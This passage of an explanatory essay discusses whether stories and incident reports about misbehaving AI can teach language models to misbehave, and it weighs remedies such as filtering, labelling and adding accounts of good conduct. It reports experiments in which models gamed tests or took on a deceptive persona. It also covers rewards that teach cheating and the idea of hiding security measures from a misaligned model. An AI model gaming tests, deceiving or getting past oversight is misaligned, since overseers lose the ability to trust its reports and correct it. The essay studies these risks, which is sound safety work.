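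Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives carefully reasoned advice. This was more efficient than training on fiction: just 3 million tokens cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples in which the AI simply declined to misbehave in similar tests reduced it only to 15%. Showing the reasons for good behaviour mattered more than showing the behaviour itself, which may also explain why stories that narrate a character's thinking help.

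### The case for publishing anyway

In response to the charge that stories like *AI 2027* may cause what they warn about, the AI Futures Project argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, for instance, seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most text on the internet comes from people who care less about it. The project expects pretraining to matter even less as companies spend more on rewarding models for solving hard problems.

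In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu and colleagues trained one version of Claude on fake documents claiming that Claude constantly games its tests, and another on documents claiming that it never does. The first version gamed a difficult task more often, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

The project used Claude 4 as an example of a model that does not behave like an AI from science fiction. But Anthropic's later account of the same family of models suggests that post-training dominates only in situations like those it covers, and that pretraining dominates elsewhere. A commenter on the project's reply had already raised this objection. Post-training cannot cover every situation, so stories could matter most in the unfamiliar emergencies that safety researchers worry about.

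A model can also learn to cheat without the influence of fiction, from rewards like the ones OpenAI found in its own training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent this.

The project's most practical argument is that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and the experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this. Their bad-conduct mixture contained about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, as much text as 180,000 stories of 30,000 tokens each, and it changed the result by at most six points. Withholding one story would make almost no difference to a model and might deprive human readers of a useful warning.

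Accounts that name a real model may deserve more care. Transformer describes a case from Anthropic's report on Claude 4 in which the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. Anthropic thought this was probably because the training data included published transcripts from its own research on deception. Those transcripts recorded a real experiment, so a thorough report on a real AI incident could have the same effect. The saline report and most of the accidents in CSET's collection carry less of this risk because the AI in them makes mistakes but doesn't try to deceive anyone.

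### Remedies

AI companies can do much more about the problem than authors can. They could filter out stories of hostile AI before training, but according to Transformer this works only if they catch roughly 90% of them. It would also remove information about AI risk that models could use to help with safety research. Selective filtering might be more useful. Alek Westover of Redwood Research suggests removing discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to get past them itself and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

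Instead of filtering out the stories, companies could label them as examples of bad behaviour. A model might then learn to recognise similar stories that nobody had labelled, which a filter can't do.

Adding accounts of good conduct has the best experimental support so far. Models that Tice and colleagues trained this way scored two to four percentage points lower, on average, across seven tests of general ability. Adding the accounts only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a company could try it without building a new model. To help supply such accounts, Aaron Silverbook received a $5,000 grant for about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, according to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. His team later provided hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

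Writers of incident reports could borrow from this without making their accidents less serious. The hospital might have a second AI agent that manages deliveries and notices that the saline order has disappeared. The agent considers reordering the saline itself but decides that a person should make that decision, so it leaves a message for the clerk, who is on holiday. The store still runs out of saline, and the report has one more contributing cause for the hospital to fix.

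A detailed story could also give an attacker ideas, particularly if it describes a real weakness that nobody has fixed. The writer can usually leave out the details an attacker would need, such as the exact wording of the supplier's email, without losing the lesson.
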